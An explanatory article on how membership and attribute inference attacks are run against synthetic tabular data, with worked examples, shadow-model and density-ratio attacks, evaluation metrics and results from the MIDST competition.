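# Membership and attribute inference from synthetic data, and why privacy is measured in the worst case

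## What a synthetic dataset is and what an attacker can learn from it

Synthetic data are artificial records that a computer model produces to stand in for real ones. *Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), an explainer that the Royal Society commissioned from the Alan Turing Institute, defines them more broadly as any data that a purpose-built model or algorithm generates for a data science task. This definition includes simulations that use no real records, such as artificial traders in a model market, and these reveal nothing about real people. Privacy becomes a concern when the model has learned from real people's records.

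A hospital holds a table of its cancer patients, with one row per person and columns for age, sex, district, tumour type and HIV status. Outside researchers want the table, but the hospital cannot share it. Instead, the hospital fits a generator to the table. A generator is a model or procedure that adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) until they capture the patterns in the rows. The hospital then samples as many new rows as it likes from the generator and publishes them as a table, called the release. Patients whose rows the generator learned from are members, and everybody else is a non-member. By design, no row of the release represents any particular member.

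### Who releases synthetic data, and the belief that it is anonymous

Real records are hard to get. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which researchers requested the individual-level data behind published papers and obtained it between 0% and 58% of the time. Releasing synthetic data is one way to address this. Synthetic health datasets include a COVID-19 collection from the US National Institutes of Health, a version of the French public health system's claims and hospital data, and records based on Israel's register of live births. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have used generators to release census data, and that more than ten well-funded companies sell the technology to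 businesses.

Many people in this field assume that artificial records are anonymous because they are artificial. *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) quotes a claim that such datasets "contain no personal data". *TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind a widely used generator, says that owners can share synthetic datasets publicly and that these datasets fall outside "GDPR-like regulations", a reference to the European Union's data protection law. A June 2021 headline on WashU Medicine's *synthetic data* page advertises data "without patient-privacy concerns". The belief also affects research practice. Medical researchers at some institutions in Canada, the United States and Italy work with such data without asking their ethics boards, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI-generated Medical Data Can Sidestep Usual Ethics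 Review, Universities Say*.

A synthetic dataset as a whole can depend on who was in the training data, even though no single row has a real person behind it for an attacker to re-identify. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) point out in *Position* that European data protection authorities therefore reject blanket claims of anonymity and want a case-by-case assessment. The paper cites a 2024 Utah statute as an example of American law moving the other way. Zhao and colleagues also screened papers from three large machine learning conferences and found that, at one of them in 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data backed their privacy statements with a formal guarantee or a test attack.

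### How generators learn

The simplest generator counts how often each value occurs in each column, after grouping ages and other numbers into bands, and fills a new row by drawing a value for each column separately. This loses the links between columns, so some of the synthetic women have prostate cancer. A Bayesian network addresses this by counting combinations of values. It puts the columns in an order and lets each depend on a few earlier ones, so the probability of a row is a product such as P(sex) × P(age) × P(tumour | sex, age). The hospital chooses how many earlier columns each one may depend on. Allowing more makes the rows more realistic but spreads the patients over more combinations, and some combinations will contain only one patient.

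A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other instead of storing counts. The generator turns random numbers into rows, and the critic learns to tell those rows from real ones. Both improve until the critic can barely tell them apart. *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (2019) presents CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables that addresses a problem that matters for privacy. In 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns that Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues examined, one value filled more than 90% of the rows. A GAN can drop the rare values in such a column with little chance that the critic will detect it. CTGAN therefore picks a value, has the generator produce rows that contain it, and gives the critic real rows that contain it too. It picks values in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency. If one value in a column occurs 10 times and the other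 9,990 times, CTGAN picks the rare value one time in five, although it fills only one row in a thousand. Training therefore uses the records of the few real people who have that value correspondingly more often.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise that has been added to real data. TabDDPM, the generator of Kotelnikov and colleagues, corrupts a real row over a fixed number of steps, 100 or 1,000 in their settings. It adds random noise to the numbers and replaces categories with random ones, with a probability that grows over the steps. A neural network learns to reverse each step. To produce a new row, the generator starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. Recent papers such as *Usefulness of Quantile-Aware Diffusion Modeling for Highly Imbalanced Tabular Data* (2026) still build on this design.

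Language models treat the table as text. GReaT, an early method, turns each row into a sentence such as "age is 34, sex is female" (*TabuLa*, 2023). A developer then either fine-tunes a smaller model on thousands of these sentences or pastes some real rows into a large model's prompt and asks for more. In both cases the model writes each new row piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it, and software turns the text back into a table. A blood test result in this text is a string of digits, and language models are good at memorizing strings. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that popular implementations of both approaches reproduce digit sequences from the real rows.

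### How a rare value gets through

We can trace a single patient's record through the arithmetic of the counting generators. Suppose the hospital's table has 1,000 rows, and one belongs to Marta, the only patient with a cardiac sarcoma (a tumour of the heart). The rows below are invented.

| Row | Age | Sex | District | Tumour | HIV status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, a typical patient | 60–69 | F | Centre | breast | negative |
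| Real, Marta | 30–39 | F | Harbour | cardiac sarcoma | positive |
| Synthetic, from separate counts | 70–79 | M | Centre | cardiac sarcoma | negative |
| Synthetic, from a Bayesian network | 30–39 | F | Harbour | cardiac sarcoma | positive |

With separate counts, each new row has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the value "cardiac sarcoma". In a release of 1,000 rows, the value appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If Marta had gone to another hospital, it would never appear. The rest of the synthetic row is other people's data, so an attacker learns only that somebody with this tumour was in the table.

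The Bayesian network reveals more about Marta if it makes age, sex, district and HIV status each depend on the tumour. Hers is the only row with a cardiac sarcoma, so given that tumour, her age band, sex, district and HIV status each get probability 1. Every synthetic row with a cardiac sarcoma is then an exact copy of hers. The hospital could prevent this by merging rare tumours into "other" before it fits the generator, but to prevent all such copies it would have to think of every rare combination of values as well as every rare value.

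Nobody can do this calculation in advance for the neural generators. Stadler and colleagues note that training determines only implicitly which features of the data a GAN keeps.

An exact copy also doesn't prove a leak. According to *TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), which presents a toolbox of attacks for testing generators, a real record in the release is a problem only if it is more likely to appear when that person was in the training data. Marta's row meets that condition, but a row for a woman in her sixties with breast cancer does not, because it would appear whether or not any one such patient was in the training data.

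### The two attacks

Membership inference means deciding from a release whether a particular person's record, the target record, was in the training data. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example, in which the attacker is an insurer. The hospital has published its synthetic cancer dataset. When Marta applies for a policy, the insurer tests whether her record was in the training data. Everyone in that data has cancer, so a "yes" discloses her diagnosis, and the insurer can refuse her or charge her more without having seen any medical records.

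How much harm this does depends on what the table records. Membership of a cancer registry, an HIV clinic or a list of loan defaulters is itself sensitive, but an attacker learns nothing new from finding someone in a register that covers every birth in a country. A panel of thirteen privacy experts convened by Pilgram and colleagues agreed that membership is worth measuring only where the attacker would learn something from it. Experiments also tend to give the attacker more advantages than a real one would have. In the test by Stadler and colleagues, the attacker chooses the target and holds the complete target record, whereas the insurer would have only the columns it knows.

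Attribute inference means using the release and some known facts about a person to work out an unknown one. Suppose a colleague of Marta's knows her age, her district and that she had a tumour of the heart. In the Bayesian network's release, every row that matches these facts is marked HIV positive. The colleague has learned something Marta may have told no one, and could pass it on to her employer or her family. Recovering all the unknown facts, and so the whole row, is called reconstruction.

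Under European law, data is anonymous only if there is little risk that someone could use it to single out a person, link records to a person, or infer facts about a person. Ganev and De Cristofaro match membership inference to the risk of linking and attribute inference to the risk of inferring facts. On their reading, a successful attack is evidence that the hospital has not dealt with the corresponding risk.

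### What the attacker holds

Every attacker considered here has the released synthetic data. What they can do with it depends heavily on what else they have, so studies that make different assumptions about this are hard to compare.

Most attackers already know something about the target. Attributes that an outsider can plausibly know, such as age, sex or postcode, are called quasi-identifiers. Which columns count as quasi-identifiers depends on the setting. A neighbour knows roughly how old Marta is and when she was in hospital, and an insurer may have her past claims. The experts on the panel wanted the organisation that holds the data to decide which columns count, and accepted that in some cases every column does.

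The attacker may also have reference data, meaning records from the same population as the training data. Comparing the release with these records helps the attacker spot anything the generator learned beyond general patterns. The insurer could use its own files, and other attackers could buy data or find a public source. Ward and colleagues mention in *Synth-MIA* that even a made-up reference set, built from histograms, has improved attacks.

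Attackers also differ in what they know about the generator. An attacker who knows its type, such as CTGAN with standard settings, can train copies of it, called shadow models, to practice on. One who has the fitted parameters can directly examine how the generator treats a given row.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and access to assume an attacker has. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker has the released data and perhaps some reference data, because a hospital can decline to say which generator it used. Houssiau and colleagues normally assume that the attacker knows the generator, following the security engineering principle that protection should not depend on keeping the method secret. That seems the safer assumption for a hospital, which will probably have to tell researchers how it made the data if it wants them to trust the results. Ganev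 and De Cristofaro assume the attacker has even more access. They write that until about 2022, a typical vendor's generator produced one dataset and was then discarded. Newer products let customers query the fitted generator and draw as many datasets as they want, so a test of one published file misses much of what an attacker could see.

Papers define "black-box" differently. For Houssiau and colleagues, a black-box attacker knows the generator exactly and can run it on any dataset, while an attacker who has only the release is "no-box". Ganev and De Cristofaro use "black-box" for someone who can query the fitted model. In the attack competition described in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026), black-box contestants did not get the model under attack but did get thirty practice models of the same type. From here on, a black-box attack uses only the generator's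 output, and a white-box attack also uses its internal parameters. A black-box attacker may or may not know the type of generator, so this has to be specified for each attack.

### What differential privacy promises

Some generators come with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which means that any given output is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record was in the training data. A number called epsilon (ε) limits how much the two likelihoods can differ, and a smaller value means a stronger guarantee. Designers usually achieve this by adding random noise while the generator learns, so that no single row can change the parameters much. The guarantee covers every possible record, including Marta's, and holds even against an attacker who knows all the other rows in the table.

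The promise applies to the procedure that made the data, so nobody can confirm it by comparing a finished release with the real table, as Jordon and colleagues stress. Keeping the promise also makes the data less accurate about unusual cases. Noise that hides whether Marta was a patient also hides whether the hospital treats cardiac sarcomas at all. Jordon and colleagues give the example of a multi-billionaire in a dataset about wealth. The generator will either get the statistics on the very rich wrong or reveal something about that person.

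## How membership inference with shadow models works

The insurer may be right by luck when it guesses from the hospital's synthetic table whether Marta was in the training data, so one guess about one release isn't enough to judge its method. Researchers therefore repeat the situation many times as a game between a challenger, who plays the hospital, and an attacker, who plays the insurer.

### The membership game

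In the version that Stadler and colleagues use, a round with a training set of 1,000 rows goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a target record, for example Marta's.
2. The challenger draws 999 other records at random from the population.
3. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, Marta's record becomes the thousandth row. On tails, the record of another random person does.
4. The challenger trains the generator on the 1,000 rows and samples a release from it.
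5. The challenger gives the attacker the release and keeps the coin flip secret.
6. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member" and wins if the guess is right.

The random replacement on tails keeps the training set the same size, so the attacker cannot win just by noticing an extra row.

The true positive rate is the share of heads rounds in which the attacker guesses "member". The false positive rate is the share of tails rounds in which the attacker guesses "member". Advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Because the coin is fair, it also equals twice the share of rounds won, minus 1. Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0. If the hospital published the real table, the attacker could look Marta up and always be right, which gives an advantage of 1.

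With separate column counts, Marta's cardiac sarcoma appears in 63% of releases if she is a member and in none if she is not (assuming nobody else in the table has it). An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the tumour appears therefore has an advantage of 0.63 and wins 82% of rounds.

Most attacks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the attacker chooses the threshold that the score must reach for a record to count as a member. Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members. The AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random heads round scores higher than a random tails round, with ties counting half. Blind guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

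The result also depends on what stays the same from round to round. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) distinguishes a game that averages over many models and records from games that fix the model, fix the target record, or fix both the record and the dataset at their worst case. In the game above, the target is fixed but the other 999 records change every round, so the score is Marta's risk averaged over many tables she might have been in.

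A hospital has only one table and wants to know the target's risk in that table. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) propose a game that keeps the other 999 real rows fixed and swaps only the target's record. The remaining randomness comes from the generator, which the challenger retrains from a different random starting point each time. They compared the two games on 1,000 records from Adult, a public extract of US census data, using Synthpop, a generator that predicts one column at a time with decision trees. The two games' AUCs differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of the records.

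### Practising on copies of the generator

An attacker who knows the type of generator can measure Marta's influence on it by training shadow models, even when the generator is a neural network and nobody can calculate that influence. According to Guépin and colleagues, Ateniese and others introduced the technique and Shokri and others popularized it as an attack on machine learning models. Stadler and colleagues adapted it to synthetic tables.

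This example uses the settings from *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023). Suppose the insurer has reference data on 10,000 people, not including Marta. It draws 4,000 training sets of 999 records each from this data. It adds Marta's record to 2,000 of the sets and a random other person's record to each of the other 2,000. It then trains a copy of the generator on each set and samples a 1,000-row release from each copy. The insurer now has 4,000 practice releases and knows which ones came from generators trained on Marta's record.

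It then reduces each practice release to a list of numbers, called features, and trains a classifier to predict from them whether Marta was in the data behind that release. Stadler et al. and Meeus et al. both use a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Finally, the insurer computes the same features on the hospital's real release and gives them to the classifier, which returns a score for Marta's membership.

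To measure how well this works, Meeus and colleagues play the game with 200 more generators, trained on records that the attacker did not have. The classifier is useful only against Marta, because it learned from examples labelled by whether her record was present. An attack on her neighbour needs new shadow models.

An attacker with more knowledge can train more realistic shadow models. If the insurer had all 999 of the other patients' records, it could use the real table for every shadow model and vary only the last row. When Guépin and colleagues tried this, the mean AUC rose from 0.601 to 0.792, but only in the game that keeps the real table fixed. For an attacker who is unsure of the generator's settings, the toolbox by Houssiau and colleagues can draw different settings for each shadow model, so that the classifier trains on the whole range of possibilities.

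### From summary statistics to counts of matching rows

A release with 1,000 rows and 15 columns holds 15,000 values, nearly all of which have nothing to do with Marta. The choice of features decides whether the classifier can find her influence among them. Stadler and colleagues tried three sets:

- summary statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation of each column
- histograms, which count how often each value occurs in each column
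- correlations between pairs of columns

A feature helps the attack only if the target's presence changes it and the generator preserves that change in the released data. A very large hospital bill can shift a column's mean, and a cardiac sarcoma diagnosis adds a new value to a histogram. The attack using these features worked on some unusual records but hardly at all on randomly chosen ones.

These features are the same whoever the target is, so they work poorly for finding people whose values are unusual only in combination. Suppose the hospital merges all rare tumours into "other" before it trains the generator. Marta is now a woman in her thirties from the Harbour district with an "other" tumour and HIV. Very few patients share all of these values, but each value is fairly common, so her record hardly changes any histogram.

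Houssiau and colleagues therefore build the features from the target record. They pick a random subset of the columns and compute the share of synthetic rows that match the target in all of them. One feature might be the share of rows from Harbour, and another the share with Marta's age band, tumour group and HIV status. They compared these counting queries with the older features on census data, using an attacker who knew every record except the target's. The attack had an AUC of 0.70 with counting queries and 0.63 with the older features. They tested only one target record, but Meeus and colleagues later found that counting queries consistently did better in their experiments as well.

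This happens because random sampling affects small and large counts differently. Suppose one other patient shares Marta's age band, tumour group and HIV status, 200 others share her district, and the generator reproduces both frequencies exactly. In a release of 1,000 rows, we expect two rows with her rare combination if she was in the training data and one if she was not. For her district, we expect 201 rows if she was in the data and 200 if she was not. Her record adds one expected row in both cases.

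The actual number of rows varies between releases. For a rare combination, it closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of at least two matches is 1 − 3e⁻² = 0.59 when we expect two, and 1 − 2e⁻¹ = 0.26 when we expect one. Guessing "member" at two or more matches therefore gives an advantage of 0.59 − 0.26 = 0.33. The number of Harbour rows typically varies by about 13 either way, which hides the one row that Marta adds.

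| Expected matches without / with Marta | Guess "member" at | True positives | False positives | Advantage | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 1 or more | 63% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 1 / 2 | 2 or more | 59% | 26% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 200 / 201 | 201 or more | 51% | 48% | 0.03 | 0.52 |

A larger release also makes the attack more accurate. If the hospital samples 10,000 rows from the same generator, we expect 20 matches for the rare combination if Marta was in the training data and 10 if she wasn't. Guessing "member" when there are 15 or more matches gives about 90% true positives and 8% false positives, so the advantage rises from 0.33 to 0.81. Customers who can draw as many rows as they like from a fitted generator can gain this larger advantage.

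The attacker does not need to know which combinations are rare. A table with 17 columns has 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible subsets of columns. Meeus and colleagues compute the counts for 100,000 randomly chosen subsets and use the random forest to find which counts are informative for this target and this generator. They also extend the method to continuous columns, where exact matches are too rare to be useful. For a column such as income, they count the synthetic rows with a value no higher than the target's.

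This version of the attack is still the standard for comparison. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) ran it against generators trained on 1,000 rows of Adult, targeting one very unusual record and one moderately unusual record.

| Generator | AUC, very unusual record | AUC, middling record |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Synthpop | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| CTGAN | 0.59 | 0.54 |
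| Bayesian network with differential privacy (ε = 10) | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The low scores for CTGAN are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because the same attack might succeed more often with better features.

### The cost in computing and data

Meeus and colleagues needed between 1.5 and 6 hours on dedicated computers to attack one record, depending on the generator and the dataset. At that rate, testing every record in a table of only 1,000 people would take up to 250 days. An insurer interested only in Marta needs one set of shadow models, but a hospital that wants to check everyone in the table before it publishes needs a thousand sets. Published tests have therefore covered very few people. Stadler and colleagues, for example, attacked ten records per dataset.

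Neural generators make the problem worse because each copy takes longer to train. Scassola and colleagues had to train a generator 1,200 times per attack, so they left out four of their eleven generators, including the diffusion model TabDDPM. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes the usual compromise for diffusion models. Researchers train one target generator and attack many known members and non-members of its training data. The attacker learns from only 20 shadow datasets. This keeps the computation manageable, but the result describes the generator as a whole and gives no separate figure for Marta.

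The attack also needs a lot of data. In experiments by Scassola and colleagues, it used 20 to 74 times as many additional records as the generator's training set contained. The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues doubts that a real attacker could get so many, especially in healthcare, where real records are scarce. Guépin and others published a version in 2023 that needs no reference data, but Scassola and colleagues report that it is much less effective. A hospital testing its own generator has less data to train it on, because it must set some records aside for the shadow models.

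Scassola and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a generator, propose a test that needs less computation because it trains the generator only twice, once on each of two sets of real records. They then train a classifier to distinguish the two releases and check whether it can also identify which training set each real record came from. If it can, the releases carry traces of individual records.

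Across datasets and generators, this test's scores rose and fell with those of the shadow-model attack for typical records (a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), but had almost no relation to them for very unusual records (0.17). The test can therefore reasonably replace the shadow-model attack for people who resemble many others, but the hospital would still need shadow models to check on Marta.

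### What membership reveals

Researchers often tell the story of Marta and the insurer with an HIV dataset instead of the cancer table. Pilgram and colleagues object that this story does not match how researchers test the attacks.

Membership tests draw their targets from the same population as the training data. If the training data is a sample of people with HIV, every target has HIV, whether or not they were in the sample. The attacker already knows this and learns only whether each target was in the sample. Pilgram and colleagues reviewed 21 membership tests and found that all make this assumption, though only one states it. The tests also assume that the attacker holds the target's complete record, which again limits what the attack can reveal. Marta's full row includes her tumour and her HIV status, so an insurer that has it already knows her diagnosis.

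Pilgram and colleagues used figures for Ottawa to simulate 322,835 residents aged 20 to 39, of whom 2,172 had HIV. They trained generators on a random 1,000 of the residents with HIV. Their attacker knew each target's age and sex, and guessed "member" if these matched a synthetic row. About 460 in 1,000 such guesses were right when the targets were people with HIV, but only 3 in 1,000 were right when the targets were young residents in general, the case in which a correct guess would reveal a diagnosis.

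Pilgram and colleagues acknowledge that matching did no better in the simulation than guessing that everyone was a member. Members made up 46% of the residents with HIV (1,000 of 2,172) and 0.3% of all the young residents, and this difference accounts for the entire gap between 460 and 3. The simulation therefore does not show that synthetic data protects the general population better.

The panel's alternative is a scenario in which being in the sample is itself sensitive. A study recruits volunteers from the whole city to test a vaccine, and an opponent of vaccination wants to know whether a particular resident took part. Here the targets and the training data come from the same population, and membership reveals something new. A study of people with HIV can also fit if everyone in it took a certain drug and the attacker wants to know who took it.

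The objection limits what we can conclude about harm from a successful attack, but it does not undermine the game as a test of the generator. If an attacker can tell from the release whether Marta's record was in the training data, then the release depends on her record, regardless of what the insurer already knows.

### Why the 50% prior matters

The coin flip gives every target a 50% chance of being a member before the attacker sees the release. This probability, called the prior, makes the game efficient because the challenger gets about equal numbers of member and non-member rounds. Real attackers usually face a different prior. If a study recruited 50,000 of a city's million residents, for example, a random resident has a 5% chance of being a member.

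Advantage and AUC do not depend on the prior, because they come from rates calculated separately for members and non-members. The chance that a "member" guess is correct, called precision, does depend on it. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

odds of membership after the guess = odds before × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

When the attack with 59% true positives and 26% false positives guesses "member", the odds of membership rise by a factor of 2.25. With a prior of 50%, that guess is right 69% of the time. With a prior of 5%, it is right 11% of the time. If the same rates held for the young residents of Ottawa, the guess would raise the probability from 0.3% to 0.7%, and the attacker would still be almost sure that a given resident was not in the HIV dataset.

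False positives matter most when members are rare. In Ottawa, if an attack identified every member but also flagged 10% of non-members, only 3% of the people it flagged would be members. If an attack has no false positives, as with spotting the cardiac sarcoma, everyone it flags is a member, however rare members are. Many researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

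Some published measures depend on the 50% prior. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) splits the real records into equal halves, trains the generator on one half, and rescales the attacker's precision so that 0.5 becomes a risk of 0 and 1 becomes a risk of 1. It treats a risk below 0.2 as very low. The 0.5 baseline comes from the equal split and would change with any other mix of members and non-members.

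Houssiau and colleagues allow for other priors in their toolbox. An attacker who is already 80% sure that Marta was a patient can reflect this in the practice data. Always guessing "member" would then be right 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% would mean the release had not improved the attacker's guesses.

### Why F1 scores need a baseline

Many evaluations of synthetic health data report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall (another name for the true positive rate):

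F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An attacker can get a high F1 score without looking at the release. If a proportion p of the targets are members and the attacker calls all of them members, recall is 1 and precision is p, so F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). With half the targets members, this comes to 0.67. With 5%, it is 0.095. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far the attack gets from this baseline towards a perfect score:

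relative F1 = (F1 − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

Their examples show that the plain score can make an attack look more or less serious than it is. An attack on a synthetic census might have an F1 of 0.9505, but nearly everyone is in a census, so the baseline is 0.95 and the relative score is only 0.01. For a study that sampled 0.5% of its population, the baseline is 0.01, so an F1 of 0.3 gives a relative score of 0.29. Some researchers treat 0.2 as the limit for an acceptable relative score, but the panel could not agree whether to recommend it.

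The corrected F1 score can still understate an attack. For example, we expect the rare combination twice with Marta and once without. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing "member" at two or more matches gives an F1 of 0.64, which is below the baseline of 0.67. The attacker gets the best F1, 0.69, by lowering the threshold to one match, but the relative score is then only 0.08. A hospital that applied the 0.2 limit would pass this generator, although the attack has an advantage of 0.33 at the two-match threshold.

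This happens because F1 doesn't count correctly identified non-members, so labeling everyone a member gives a score that is hard to beat when half of them are. The same attack has an AUC of 0.71. The baseline for AUC is 0.5 whatever the proportion of members, so, as Pilgram and colleagues note, it needs no adjustment for that proportion.

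## Membership attacks that use density, distance or knowledge of the generator

A hospital that wants to check all 1,000 of its patients cannot train thousands of shadow models for each one. Researchers have therefore developed attacks that score any record directly from the released synthetic data, or that reuse a small set of shadow models for every target.

### Counting the synthetic rows near the target

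If a generator has memorized Marta's record, some synthetic rows should lie very close to it. In a distance attack, the attacker measures the distance from the target record to every synthetic row and keeps the smallest. The smaller it is, the more likely the attacker is to call the target a member. If distance means the number of columns in which two rows differ, the Bayesian network's copy of Marta's row is at distance 0, and the synthetic row from separate counts is at distance 4. Attackers usually rescale numerical columns first, so that a hospital bill in euros doesn't outweigh an age in years.

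A Monte Carlo attack uses more than the single nearest row. The attacker picks a radius and computes

score = synthetic rows within the radius of the target ÷ all synthetic rows

Both attacks take little compute. In the *Synth-MIA* experiments by Ward and colleagues, a distance attack on up to 2,000 records took 0.14 seconds on average.

Attacks that rely on closeness will call typical patients members and unusual patients non-members, although the unusual patients' presence changes the release most. For example, the release will contain many rows identical to that of a woman in her sixties with breast cancer, whether or not she was in the training data, so her distance will be 0 and her Monte Carlo score will be high in both cases.

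### Dividing by what is common anyway

The attacker can correct for this with reference data. Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, proposed an attack called DOMIAS, which scores a target x by a ratio of densities:

score(x) = density of the release at x ÷ density of the reference data at x

For categorical data, the density at x is the share of rows with the values in x. Suppose again that the hospital has merged rare tumours into "other", and one patient in 1,000 shares Marta's age band, tumour group and HIV status. The table compares her with a typical patient, assuming the generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

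| Target | Reference rows like hers, per 1,000 | Expected release rows, without / with her | Ratio, without / with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | 40 | 40 / 41 | 1.00 / 1.03 |
| Marta | 1 | 1 / 2 | 1.00 / 2.00 |

By density alone, the typical patient looks about 20 times more like a member than Marta does. The division removes this difference, because a combination that is common in the population is common in both datasets. The ratio then reflects only the excess in the release. Marta's presence doubles her ratio, while the typical patient's ratio hardly changes.

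The division also removes the effect of units. The density of a continuous column depends on the scale the attacker uses. Switching from euros to the logarithm of euros stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, but at any given point it multiplies the densities of the release and the reference data by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

The ratio is noisy. A release of 1,000 rows might contain no rows like Marta's, or four, by chance. The reference data can cause even larger errors, because a small mistake in a tiny denominator changes the ratio a lot, and the denominator is zero if a combination is missing from the reference data. Attackers therefore smooth the data first. One common method, kernel density estimation, replaces each row with a small bump and adds the bumps up. Van Breugel and colleagues also used a neural network to estimate the densities. The network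 helped when there was enough data, but most of the improvement over earlier attacks came from dividing by the reference density.

They also tested the attack on about 40,000 heart failure records, using a neural generator. The attack worked much better on a minority of patients who took a particular type of blood pressure drug than on everyone else. Under most of the older attacks, this minority wrongly appeared safer than average. A hospital that tests its release only with closeness scores could therefore wrongly conclude that these patients are at less risk than others.

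### Predicting a hidden column

Another sign of memorization is that a member's values are easier to guess from the release. German, Samira and colleagues (2025), in *MIA-EPT*, turned this into an attack. To apply it to Marta, the insurer would go through the following steps:

1. Train a model on the release to predict one column, such as HIV status, from all the others.
2. Hide Marta's HIV status, predict it from the rest of her record, and note the error.
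3. Do the same for every other column, which gives a list of errors called an error profile.
4. Give the profile to a classifier that has learned to tell members' profiles from non-members'.

Most women in their thirties are HIV negative, so a model that correctly predicts "positive" for Marta may have learned it from near copies of her row in the synthetic data. A small prediction error alone doesn't show membership, because a typical patient's values are easy to predict from other people's data. The attacker therefore also gives the classifier the true values, and trains it using practice generators whose members they know.

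German and colleagues used 25 practice generators for each type of diffusion model and attacked every target with the same classifier. Their attack takes less work than the shadow-model attack, mainly because it doesn't need a new classifier for each person. At a threshold that mislabelled 10% of non-members, it found 20% of members for TabDDPM and 15% for TabSyn, a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the table. Guessing would find 10%. The practice generators had the same architecture as the target, so the insurer would have to know or guess which one the hospital used, although German and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the type of generator.

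### Attacks built for one family of generators

An attacker who knows the generator's algorithm can look only at the statistics that the algorithm preserves. Many generators for tables measure a limited set of marginals, which are counts of how often each combination of values occurs in a few chosen columns. They add noise to these counts and produce rows that match the noisy counts. One such generator, MST, uses just enough pairs of columns to link them all, which is 14 pairs for a table with 15 columns. Marta's record can influence the release mainly through those 14 sets of counts, so looking at other combinations mostly adds noise to the attack.

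Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, built an attack called MAMA-MIA on this idea. The attacker doesn't know which combinations the generator chose for the hospital's table, but can run the choosing step on samples of reference data and stop before the slow part, in which the generator produces rows. After 50 such runs, the attacker knows how often the generator picks each combination. The score for a target is a weighted sum of density ratios:

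score = Σ (times chosen × share of release with the target's values ÷ share of reference data with them)

The score is a sum over combinations of columns. Suppose MST pairs tumour with HIV status in 48 of the 50 runs, and age with district in 10. If Marta's tumour group and HIV status are twice as common in the release as in the reference data, and her age and district are equally common in both, these two pairs contribute 48 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 106. A person whose values are equally common in both datasets would get 58 from the same pairs.

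Golob and colleagues compared MAMA-MIA with a shadow-model attack that used counting queries and 4,000 shadow datasets. They trained each of three generators on 1,000 demographic records, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 10.

| Generator | AUC, MAMA-MIA | AUC, shadow models | Computing time, MAMA-MIA | Computing time, shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.614 | 0.599 | 14 minutes | 1.8 days |
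| PrivBayes (a Bayesian network) | 0.578 | 0.565 | 11 seconds | 6.4 hours |
| Private-GSD (an evolutionary search) | 0.612 | 0.498 | 6 minutes | 8.9 days |

The AUC varied by about 0.1 from trial to trial, so the two attacks are roughly tied on the first two generators. The saving in time is much clearer. DOMIAS uses the same kind of ratio but estimates the density over all columns at once, so it did not do significantly better than guessing in the main comparison.

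These results are consistent with the privacy guarantee, since ε = 10 lets one person's record change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000. The setting also favoured the attackers, whose reference data included the training records among some 200,000 others. *Synth-MIA*, by Ward and colleagues, cites this work as a reason for hospitals to keep their choice of generator secret.

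### The MIDST competition

Diffusion models store no table of counts, so an attacker has no list of preserved marginals to exploit. Canada's Vector Institute ran the MIDST competition from December 2024 to February 2025 to test how well people could attack these models. The organisers, Shafieinejad and colleagues, trained each model on a sample of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank's records, which contain about a million. For each model, contestants received a list of transactions, half of them from its training sample, and scored how likely each one was to be a member of that sample.

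There were two white-box and two black-box tracks. In each pair, one track used a single table of transactions and the other added linked tables about clients, accounts and loans. Everyone could practise on 30 models with known members, and the final ranking was based on 20 new models. The score was the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, so guessing would score 10%.

The competition drew 71 participants and more than 700 submissions. A team from Carnegie Mellon University won every track.

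| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, linked tables | 35% | none clearly above guessing |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, linked tables | 23% | 20% |

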